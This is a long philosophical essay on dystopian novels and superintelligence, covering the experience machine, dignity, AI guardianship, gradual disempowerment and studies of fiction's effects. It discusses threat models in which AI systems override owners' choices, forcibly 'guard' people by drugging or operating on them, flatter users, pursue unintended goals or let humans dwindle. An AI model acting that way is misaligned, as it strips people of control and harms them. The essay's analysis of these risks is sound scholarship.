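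People might refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Everyone who hears his story believes they are already living in reality. The EA Forum entry *Reversal test* describes one way to check for this bias, which is to present the proposed change as the way things already are.

Felipe De Brigard's *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) reversed Nozick's question about the experience machine. De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and to say whether they would disconnect. One version made real life worse than the simulation, another made it better, and a third was neutral. Reality no longer had the large majority that Nozick had expected. De Brigard concluded that people may dislike abandoning the life they have known, whether it is real or simulated.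 His sample was small. If he divided the students equally among the three versions, each result came from 24 people, and any figure near half had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Basil Smith proposed a more respectable motive, according to the abstract of *Experience machine experiments*. Anyone who leaves the machine loses the people they know there, and it may be rational to want to keep those relationships. Later surveys suggest that relationships matter a great deal to these choices. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers accepted that concern for relationships could make status quo bias look larger than it is, but thought the bias had still influenced De Brigard's respondents. He and De Brigard both concluded that intuitions about the machine give no strong reason to reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure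 and pain make a life go well or badly.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. He points to virtual environments such as Second Life, whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But those users are interacting with real people, whereas Nozick's story leaves open whether anyone else in the machine is conscious. This matters because someone who stays connected to be with conscious friends is in contact with an important part of reality, and would have lost that contact without knowing it if the friends were only images.

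The surveys weaken Nozick's evidence but don't refute his conclusion. They measure what people would choose, which doesn't establish what is good for them. The citizens of the World State, for example, would vote to keep Mond's system. The surveys also cast doubt on readers' reactions to *Brave New World*. Readers judge Huxley's society from outside, as the Savage does, and some of their disgust may be ordinary reluctance to give up a familiar life for a strange one.

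Most of the World State is not an illusion. Lenina's job and friends are real, and so would be a career or marriage that a superintelligent adviser chose for somebody. Nozick discussed a closer but less often quoted case, a "result machine" that would produce in the world whatever results a person wanted to bring about. He found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. A person could ask the machine to cure a disease and the patients would really recover, but the person would not have achieved the cure themselves.

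Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2007 post, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He considers a pill that would give a scientist the joy of discovery without the discovery, and says he would want the discovery too. He values happiness, but not everything he values can be reduced to it. For him, an AI that aimed only to make people happy would have the wrong goal even if it succeeded perfectly. Mond could answer that his citizens no longer want to discover anything, so they lose nothing they care about.

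### Whether wants can be trusted

Whether this answer works depends on where the citizens' wants came from. People form adaptive preferences when they fit their wants to the options left to them. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to lasting poverty, in which people may report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little. A government that relied on such reports could treat resignation as a success.

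Huxley's citizens differ from Aesop's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave up on them. Lenina, for example, has never wanted solitude or Shakespeare. The state decided both what she could have and what she would want, and it made the two match before she was old enough to object. Her satisfaction is therefore even weaker evidence of a good life than the fox's.

No one chooses the influences that first shape them, and a child who grows up loving music because her parents played it has not been wronged. A fairer test is whether people would keep a preference after learning how they acquired it and seeing what else was possible. The World State prevents almost everyone from taking this test by banning history and old books. Helmholtz Watson, who learns a little about the alternatives, chooses a stormy island for his exile.

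Mond passes the test, since he knew what he was losing when he gave up science and he still defends the choice. He is the only person in the novel who understands the bargain well enough to accept it, but he is exempt from its terms. He did not choose for himself the life he defends for others. He complains that happiness is a hard master, particularly other people's happiness, and he reads the books he forbids them.

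In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that freedom means not being subject to another's arbitrary power, a test that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life and still be unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. The slave has to stay in favour and depends on the master's character rather than on any right of his own. Pettit's account closely fits the World State. Mond tells his prisoners that since he makes the laws, he can also break them. No citizen could stop him if he became cruel.

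A person can be unfree in Pettit's sense and still have a very good life. To show that domination is wrong even when it makes people happy, a critic of Mond needs a further claim about what people are owed. Critics usually express this claim in terms of "dignity".

### Three meanings of dignity

In the oldest of the modern arguments, every person has equal dignity. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that a thing with a price can be replaced by something equivalent, while a person has a dignity that is above all price. This conflicts with Mond's view that contentment is worth what people lose for it. If Kant is right, no amount of soma could compensate an Epsilon whom technicians stunted as an embryo, because they used him merely as a means. He would still have his dignity, since it never depended on his intelligence.

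Catholic teaching reaches a similar conclusion from the belief that God created every person in his own image. People who hold this belief can condemn the World State without deciding whether its citizens live impressive lives. Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, on 15 May 2026. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), this was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers. The National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) describes the new letter as placing questions about dignity, labour and the common good within the tradition that *Rerum Novarum* began.

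Other writers use "dignity" to mean self-government, the idea that adults should run their own lives even when someone else would run them better. Kant also connected dignity with autonomy, but he meant the capacity to act on a moral law that one's own reason recognises, which has little to do with personal choices such as what to eat. Self-government in the everyday sense comes in degrees, and people can lose it through illness, coercion or habit.

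Dignity can also mean an excellence, such as courage, wisdom or nobility, that anyone can develop but some people have more of than others. Mond says that civilization has no need of nobility or heroism, which he regards as symptoms of political inefficiency. He recommends soma as "Christianity without tears" because it supplies the patience and forgiveness that people once gained through years of moral training. The Savage believes the training was a large part of what made these qualities admirable.

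Two well-known critics of biotechnology cite Huxley's novel in their arguments. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, argued for a ban on human cloning in *Preventing a Brave New World* (2001). He sees Huxley's citizens as healthy, contented people who no longer govern themselves, love or think, and who would not mind if they knew. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama opens *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) by comparing the dystopias of Orwell and Huxley. He thinks Huxley's is the subtler threat because it has no obvious victims. In his view, equal rights depend on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could alter.

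Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that the World State in *Brave New World* uses technology to cripple human capacities, whereas transhumanists hope to use it to extend them. He also distinguished dignity as a moral status from dignity as an excellence. He argued that beings with greater capacities could share that moral status with ordinary humans and might have more of the excellence.

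Bostrom is right about Brave New World, where nobody receives a clear improvement and even the Alphas are designed to stay emotionally childish. He also has a good answer to Fukuyama, since modern societies already give equal rights to people of very unequal ability. His reply is weaker against Kass's worry that people might gradually choose to give up demanding lives for comfort, without any state crippling them. That worry is also more relevant to a superintelligent adviser, which could leave all human capacities intact but make it unnecessary to use them.

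### The happy slave and the guardian

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that AGI would end human autonomy even if it always acted in humanity's best interests. This raises the question Mond and the Savage debate, though Krook does not mention Huxley. His nearest fictional example is the film *WALL-E*, in which overweight passengers are carried about in flying chairs. He predicts that as AI gives better advice, people will ask it what to eat, whom to date, what job to take and how to vote, until it seems irrational to decide anything for themselves and get a worse result. Companies and governments will come to prefer its decisions too.

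Krook calls the loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate", and uses the happy slave as an example. Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were content and so did not need freedom. Krook answers by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

Douglass's testimony refutes the slaveholders' claim, but it supports Krook's argument less than he supposes. If the slaves were miserable, their example can't show that freedom matters more than happiness, because they had neither. Krook adds that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. If that were so, Mond's second premise would be false, and nobody would ever have to choose between contentment and freedom. Krook's example doesn't cover the difficult case of someone who lacks freedom but really is content.

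Krook also compares life under AGI to conservatorship, imagining that AGI places all humans under one for their own good. In a conservatorship, a judge finds someone incapable of managing their own affairs and appoints a guardian to do it. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years, with her father in charge of her money and daily schedule, while she continued to tour and perform. In 2021 she told a court that she wanted her life back.

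Spears's case shows how it feels to lose control of one's life. But she objected to the arrangement, and it is far from clear that her guardian's decisions served her interests, so her case cannot isolate the harm of being governed well. It is better evidence of how hard such arrangements are to leave.

Krook's discussion of self-driving cars also makes his claim about compensation look too strong. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's driverless cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. If no reward could make up for lost autonomy, people should keep driving and accept the injuries, but most would probably give up driving for that much safety. They might feel differently about a car Krook imagines, which refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. That car overrules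 its owner's decision about what is worth a risk, rather than just taking over the task of driving. Krook admits that it is unclear where to draw the line, and this distinction would be a good place to start.

### A contented client who can leave

Suppose a woman consults a superintelligent adviser about everything and always does what it recommends. It tells her the truth and does not try to change what she wants. She is content, and she can end the arrangement whenever she likes. The table compares her with a citizen of the World State and with someone under Krook's compulsory guardian. The verdicts are this report's own.

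| Meaning of dignity | World State citizen | Person under a compulsory AI guardian | Client who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal worth | Violated, since the state makes people to fit jobs | Probably violated, since a competent adult has no say | Respected, as long as the adviser serves her ends |
| Self-government | Almost none | None in the matters the guardian controls | She keeps the right to decide but hardly uses it |
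| Excellence | The state prevents it | Likely to decline from lack of practice | Depends on how she spends her time |

In her case the adviser does not use her as a mere means, but Kant would still have disapproved. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he complained of people much like her, who need make no effort because they have a book to think for them, a pastor to act as their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. He blamed this on laziness and cowardice and urged them to use their own understanding. He accused them of failing to live up to their worth, but he did not imply that they had lost it.

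Some ways of handing over decisions are also honourable. A monk who vows obedience lets his abbot decide where he lives and what work he does. Catholics have admired such vows for well over a thousand years, and few would say that he had given up his dignity. He has chosen the life for a reason he understands, and the abbot is bound by the same rule. The client might have a comparable reason, for instance that she finds decisions exhausting and would rather give her attention to her children. If her only reason is that the adviser is usually right, the comparison with the monk is weaker.

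Krook bases his account of autonomy on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people differ from animals in having desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but wish he didn't. By this standard too, a client who has thought about her dependence and is glad of it may be governing herself, and Krook needs a further argument to call her a slave.

By Pettit's test, she has no master if the adviser cannot act against her wishes and she can leave without losing much. But somebody presumably owns the system. If its owner could quietly change the advice, she would depend on the owner's goodwill, as the slave depends on the kind master's. She would be unfree even if the owner never interfered, and she could not tell this from the quality of the advice.

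Her right to leave may also become worthless. Krook thinks that skills, like muscles, waste away without use. After twenty years with the adviser, she would have no recent practice in choosing a job or judging a stranger's character, and every decision she made alone would probably turn out worse than one made with the adviser. That would give her a good reason to stay, which would grow stronger each year. Leaving would be harder still if employers, banks and friends had come to expect decisions as good as the adviser's. She could stay able to leave by regularly making some real decisions without help, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

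Voting is a special case because a voter's choice affects other people. If one voter follows an adviser, the others still decide the election, but if 50 million follow the same company's system, its advice determines who governs, even though each of them can leave at any time. An arrangement that respects every client's dignity could therefore end collective self-government without anyone objecting.

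Whether the client's life is admirable depends on what she does with it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology can do everything that people now need to do, and do it better. He thinks life there could still be very good. People could enjoy great pleasure and richer experiences, do things for their own sake, take on goals that require personal effort, and take part in traditions that matter to them. An adviser can tell the client to learn the violin and how to practise, but she has to play it herself. Under its guidance, she could develop patience and skill that she would never have developed alone.

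Mond removed difficult pursuits along with suffering, while Bostrom's utopia would keep the pursuits without the suffering. The Savage might object that a difficulty people can switch off is no real danger. Robert Louis Stevenson, whom The New Atlantis quotes, thought that people love excitement and hope more than comfort. He added that a man does not think so when he is hungry, but "thinks so again as soon as he is fed". A client with a good adviser would always be fed, so she might come to want risks that the adviser was built to spare her.

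People may want control itself, not just its benefits. If they do, even a bloodless and comfortable transfer of power to a superintelligence would leave humanity with less of what it wants. People have tried for much of history to control their food supply, their illnesses and one another, which fits this view. But control helps with almost any aim, so seeking it does not show that people value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody knows whether such people would keep control or gladly hand it over.

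The client's arrangement is easiest to defend while she is the exception, because other people still make decisions, compare results and could help her if she left. If everyone lived as she does, they would have no one outside the arrangement to learn from, and the right to leave would depend on people who had never seen anyone use it.

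## What the novels cannot show about superintelligence

Huxley never imagined a superintelligent adviser, so the more an argument depends on one, the less his novel can support it. A more basic objection is that no novel is evidence about the future.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky made this objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had coined the phrase in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. More than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films, but they treated them as historical evidence. When told to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they answered that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once did something similar when he indignantly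 defended a character in a Vernor Vinge novel because the man had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

Novelists choose futures that make good stories, so the futures in novels are not a representative sample of those that could happen. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films do not show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". The three dystopias share this bias because their plots need D-503, Winston and the Savage to be alive.

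A novelist also cannot express doubt about the details of a story. Yudkowsky makes fun of this with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Novelists have to pick one, and each choice makes the scene easier to picture and less likely to come true. The invented probabilities below show how quickly a future like Orwell's becomes less likely as details are added.

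| Detail added to the prediction | Chance of this detail, given those above it | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps a government keep total control for a century | 10% | 10% |
| Three such governments divide the world | 20% | 2% |
| They are always at war | 30% | 0.6% |
| They watch people through screens at home | 50% | 0.3% |
| They shrink the language so that nobody can think of dissent | 10% | 0.03% |

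Readers of Orwell can vividly picture what the last row describes but can hardly picture the first, which is over 300 times as likely. People who dismiss the comparison should also consider these figures, because proving that Newspeak could never work would refute the last row without making the first any less likely.

A novel can still refute a universal claim by supplying a counterexample. One coherent exception, however improbable, would refute the claim that nothing can be wrong in a society where everyone is content, and the World State may be one. But the World State is not evidence that conditioning would work on real infants, since Huxley simply wrote that it did. He also invented the experiments in Cyprus and Ireland that Mond describes, so they are not evidence about human nature. A novel can also contain an argument that readers can check for themselves. Goldstein's account of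 the four ways a ruling class can fall can be judged apart from the story, and Caplan tested it against Soviet history.

The novels also supply words, such as "telescreen" and "doublethink", for things that otherwise take a sentence to describe. Yudkowsky distrusts such shorthand and quotes Orwell's warning in "Politics and the English Language" that ready-made phrases blur or even change a writer's meaning. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or like *A.I.* Asking whether it will be like Orwell's or Huxley's has the same fault, because it leaves out every future without a human ruler or without people.

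### States that need people

All three fictional states are built around human labour, and two of them deliberately stop machines from making life easier. Goldstein's book explains that machines could have ended hunger, overwork and illiteracy within a few generations. The Party prevents this because people with leisure and education would notice that the ruling minority serves no purpose. It therefore uses up the surplus in war. Building a Floating Fortress takes as much labour as building several hundred cargo ships, and the Party eventually scraps it and builds another.

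Mond has thousands of plans for labour-saving processes in his Inventions Office and uses none of them. The World State could synthesize all its food, but he keeps a third of the population on the land because farming takes longer. In *We*, a test of the *Integral*'s engines kills about ten workers, and D-503 notes with pride that the others did not break their rhythm. The One State can spare any particular worker, but it still needs workers to build the rocket.

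Suppose AI could do all the work in the states in these novels, including that of the police, clerks and engineers. O'Brien would still need people to rule, though perhaps not all 300 million inhabitants of Oceania. He defines power as power over human beings and thinks one man asserts it by making another suffer, so obedient machines would not satisfy him. Mond cares about his subjects' happiness and might keep them in comfort with nothing to do. But the World State makes people to fit jobs, and if the jobs disappeared, it could let humanity dwindle without killing anybody, by growing fewer embryos. In *We*, the State Journal already tells citizens that machines have been more perfect than they were, and a Benefactor who believed this might question whether to keep the citizens.

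If work were automated in these novels, people would survive only if their rulers happened to want them. An AI system in the same position might have no use for either victims or contented subjects. It would then have no reason to torture people, drug them or operate on their brains, and it might use their land and electricity for something else. In that case, extinction or neglect would be a more natural fear than tyranny.

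*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes a letter that the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed, repair and build them. He then imagined machines that could reproduce in ways nobody could yet conceive.

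Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this idea into a bargaining model. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of the world's resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An entirely selfish AI will agree to leave them that much only if doing without their help would reduce its output by more than a tenth. If its output would fall by only 5 per cent, it will give up at most 5 per cent of the resources, half of what people need. Both sides might accept such a bargain peacefully, but people would still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

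People can bargain with threats even if an AI needs no help from them. In the same example, they could still hold out for their tenth if they could destroy more than a tenth of the AI's output in a conflict. But the damage people can do becomes a smaller share of that output as the AI grows more productive. A threat of this kind is central to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot". Robots surround the last people in a factory. The only thing the people have to bargain with is the secret formula for making more robots, and one of them has already burned it.

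Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will eventually stop needing people. He discusses the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. Mohseni also cites Matthew Barnett's view that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them. That is true of deliberate harm, but the AI could still harm people by taking their farmland for its own use. The only other protection left in the model is that the AI cares about people and gives them their share without being forced to.

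### Power without a ruler

Each novel represents power through a ruler, though Big Brother may not be a real person. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even though no one sets out to take it from them. Its argument does not draw on the novels.

Societies serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that economies, cultures and states have never been able to work without people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay, and she has the money because she works too. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

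If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human supervision fall behind. Wages shrink, so people have less say in what the economy produces. Workers stop learning skills that machines will soon have, which makes the machines more necessary.

Culture could lose a similar restraint. Beliefs that ruined their followers used to run short of people to spread them, but AI systems could keep spreading them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. In one version of this, human rulers use AI to replace disobedient soldiers, but the argument doesn't require anyone to be planning a tyranny.

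People can lose influence even when one system makes up for a failure in another. If wages collapse, the state can tax AI companies and support everyone. People then keep an income, but they lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state gains power over them. This could happen even if every firm, official and customer did what seemed sensible at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence falls, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. Virtual worlds and drugs that produce pleasant moods might still be cheap, so people could have something like Huxley's soma but too little food. Of Ord's three types, this future is closest to the undesired dystopia, which none of the three novels illustrates. Kulveit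 and colleagues do not themselves make the comparison with soma or with Ord's types.

The most detailed criticism of it is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the forum LessWrong. The notes argue that wages may disappear, but income will still go to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. Competition does not require AI systems to own anything. The owners will also be the main customers, so culture will have to please them. The notes also argue that it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would all lose power, when they could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to. They acknowledge that everyone might lose power even if AI companies solved alignment, but consider this about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

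If the notes are right, there is a ruler after all, and Orwell is relevant again. But ownership has failed to protect a ruling class before. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was strong at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Companies and ministries will also run many of the AI systems, and a system that serves a ministry well may do little for the people the ministry is supposed to serve.

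The notes contain an unexpectedly strong case for the other side. In their scenario, hundreds of firms compete to sell AI that flatters its users. People come to think it fine for AI systems to pursue projects of their own, and they prefer advisers that play down where this is leading. Truthful AI is on sale, but few people want it. The result is close to Huxley's world, except that customers' choices bring it about instead of the Controllers.

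According to the notes, a slow problem should also leave time to respond. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, likewise relies on political remedies, because people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less as politicians come to rely on AI to draft and explain laws. If they are right, voters would do best to act while governments still need them for more than their votes.

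Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would wait quietly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that they say little about organised resistance. His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. The novels partly support him, since I-330, Winston and Helmholtz all notice what is wrong and act. But they know whom to blame, and a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers, so the resistance Jedlička describes has its best chance early in the process.

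In a comment under Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett suggests that a peaceful decline of human power could be good from an impartial point of view, and observes that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But other people gained what the aristocrats lost. Whether anyone would gain from a transfer of power to AI depends on whether an AI system's life can go well or badly, which nobody knows.

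*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the less radical suggestion that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. Many people already rely on doctors and pilots in this way. But they can change doctors, and others can take away a pilot's licence, so the suggestion is most reassuring where people can still withdraw the power they have handed over.

### Two stories in which machines run human life

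Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) predates all three novels and comes much closer than they do to depicting gradual disempowerment. People live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, medicine and music, and they spend their time exchanging ideas. Their bodies have grown feeble. As Taylor and Dorin recount, the end comes when the apparatus that mends the Machine falls into disrepair.

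In Forster's "The Machine Stops", a Central Committee announces changes but does not cause them. It yields to one pressure after another, and people call the result progress. Each worker understands his own part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. Kuno, who has climbed to the surface and seen that people can live there, tells his mother that the Machine no longer does what its makers wanted, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". The story therefore includes both a society without a ruler and the fear that the Machine would neglect people. It does not show what a superintelligence might do, because the Machine gives no sign of thinking and fails from poor maintenance, whereas a more capable system would presumably repair itself.

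Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) has machines that do not break down. Underhill, who sells household robots in an American town, loses his business when sleek black humanoids arrive offering free service to anyone who signs over their property. Their directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, but guarding takes priority over obeying. The humanoids take away anything that could hurt a person, and they drug or operate on people who remain unhappy. Sledge, their inventor, built them after a terrible war and made sure no human could ever tamper with them. When he tries to destroy them, they operate on his brain. He wakes up content, and Underhill learns to say that he is very happy himself.

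The operation recalls the one in *We*, but no Benefactor orders it, and the humanoids, who do not need people, gain nothing from it. They go on caring for people because of an instruction that nobody can now correct, so Williamson's story illustrates lock-in more clearly than any of the three novels. It also shows why a well-meant order may not be enough. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) warns that a machine that followed human orders exactly would be undesirable, because orders can conflict and words are ambiguous. He does not discuss Williamson, whose humanoids receive two conflicting orders in a single sentence.

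Neither story is better evidence of what will happen than *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Neither portrays a capable, indifferent AI, because Williamson's machines care too much and Forster's Machine stops working. Such an AI would be hard to write about for the reason Bostrom gave, since the story might be over before the characters knew it had started.

### Whether the fear itself comes from science fiction

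Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, turned the charge of relying on fiction against people who fear superintelligence. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". He does not leave it there, but sets out six premises that he thinks Bostrom's argument needs:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a computer could in principle imitate it.
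3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including much more intelligent ones.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself, again and again.

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true, so the premises matter more than the trope. The history is also less simple than the charge suggests. Taylor and Dorin trace the fear that machines might displace people to the 1860s, when Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machines in a letter written nine years before his novel *Erewhon*. In about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall gave a talk to a Cambridge debating club in which he described a learning machine that could make others like itself. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence. The idea therefore appeared in speculation about evolution before science fiction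 adopted it.

Ceglowski also argued from the AI of his day. Its successes came from feeding huge amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks, and he saw nothing such a network could adjust to make itself smarter. His description of the method still largely fits in 2026, but his conclusion looks much weaker, because systems trained this way now write software and do some of the research that goes into their successors. The sixth premise therefore no longer describes something that happens only in stories. Mohseni also cites several experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers did not intend.

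The fifth premise has held up less well. Training a new frontier model still takes enormous datacentres and a long time, and people still decide what to build, so no machine has yet redesigned itself at electronic speed. The sudden explosion that Ceglowski mocked has not happened, though some developments in real AI now resemble its early stages.

His own remedy was better science fiction. He recommended the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, arguing that writers who had lived through war and totalitarian rule knew more about the limits of utopian thinking than most British and American writers. Zamyatin fits that description, since the Cheka arrested him twice.

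## Experiments and surveys on how dystopian stories affect people

Ceglowski's call for better science fiction assumes that stories change how people think about AI. Researchers can test this assumption by showing people a story and asking for their opinions afterwards, though the results wouldn't show whether fiction is evidence about the future. Participants in the studies below did not read *We*, *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Brave New World*, so the results apply to those novels only by analogy.

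### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments on whether dystopian fiction makes Americans more willing to justify radical political action. Participants read about 1,700 words from the start of a novel, then watched about 17 minutes of clips from the films based on it. Most got *The Hunger Games*, in which a government makes children kill one another on television. Some in the first experiment got *Divergent*, in which everyone must join one of five factions. Each experiment also had a control group that answered the questions without reading or watching anything first.

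In the main questions, participants rated how justifiable various actions are if people see a government as unjust, using a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

The first experiment used 272 adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The second used 408 students from 28 colleges and universities. One group of them watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, to test whether violence alone had the same effect. The third used 293 students at one university, some of whom read and watched real news about the violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014.

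| Experiment | Groups compared | Average score for violent protest | Average score for armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Hunger Games* and no media | 20 and 12 | 22 and 13 |
| 1 | *Divergent* and no media | 18 and 12 | 24 and 13 |
| 2 | *Hunger Games* and no media | 31 and 24 | 31 and 22 |
| 3 | *Hunger Games* and no media | 30 and 25 | 29 and 24 |
| 3 | *Hunger Games* and Thai news | 30 and 23 | 29 and 23 |

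The *Fast and Furious* clips produced no significant increase. When Jones and Paris pooled the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average score for violent protest from 21 to 27 and for destroying property from 28 to 34. It did not change the average for civil disobedience, which was already above 70.

In their summary for the politics website Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the increases as seven to eight percentage points. These figures refer to the rise in the slider's average position, though a reader could easily mistake them for the share of people who came to accept violence. Even after the clips, the average stayed much closer to "never" than to "always".

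The third experiment is the weakest. The *Hunger Games* group scored only about 5 points higher than people who had seen nothing, and the difference was not statistically significant. Jones and Paris emphasise the larger gap between fiction and news, and conclude that fiction can be more powerful than real events. But when participants were asked how effective violent action would be, the fiction group averaged 41, the control group 38 and the news group 33. More than half of the gap between fiction and news on this question came from the news group's lower score, so footage of tear gas and gunfire may have put some people off violence. Jones and Paris also used statistical tests that look only for an increase, which makes it easier for a result to count as significant. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* slightly overstates the evidence when it describes it as consistent in the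 abstract.

Only 2 of the 973 participants correctly guessed a hypothesis, so people were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Trust in politicians did not fall after the clips, and support for open debate rose slightly, so the experiments did not support the common belief that dystopias make people cynical about politics. Jones and Paris asked their questions in the same session as the clips, though, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the following week. They think it highly unlikely that such a story would by itself lead people to protest in the streets.

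It is hard to say whether the three older novels would have the same effect. Jones and Paris suggest that people become more open to rebellion because of the story's central lesson. In the *Hunger Games* clips, the heroine fights the government and inspires others to bomb a dam. In Orwell's novel, Winston ends up loving Big Brother, and in Huxley's, the Savage hangs himself. If Jones and Paris are right, Orwell's readers might become no more willing to justify rebellion, or even less so, because his novel presents resistance as hopeless. *We* seems the most likely of the three to work like *The Hunger Games*, since its revolt is still going on when the book ends. The *Divergent* clips are closest to *We* in subject, because they show a government controlling people through implants, but in the clips the heroine breaks into a government building and the mind control ends.

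In any case, someone who thinks violence against an unjust government is sometimes justified has not thereby formed an opinion about superintelligence.

### Science fiction and killer robots

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) came closer to the subject with a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to their summary for Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, several of them about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of the films. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

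Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference. In an earlier survey, Carpenter similarly found that support for a campaign against the weapons did not depend on whether the campaign's name included "killer robots". These results suggest that the public was already uneasy about the weapons, although opponents had accused the campaign of frightening people with science fiction.

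People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were the exception. They opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, and even more strongly if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter call the effect strong but give no figure for it in the summary.

The first part of this finding is only a correlation, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines that run amok. The second part is better evidence of cause and effect, because the two halves of the sample differed only in the order of the questions. But it shows the effect of reminding fans about films they saw long ago, and is weak evidence of what watching *The Terminator* did to them at the time. Most respondents gave moral or military reasons for their fears, and few cited science fiction.

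Killer robots are also a poor proxy for the dangers in the three novels. People fear the robots because they might kill someone, but the novels are mainly about life under total control. Someone unmoved by every film on Young and Carpenter's list could still find Huxley's Mustapha Mond disturbing.

### Hopes and fears in stories about AI

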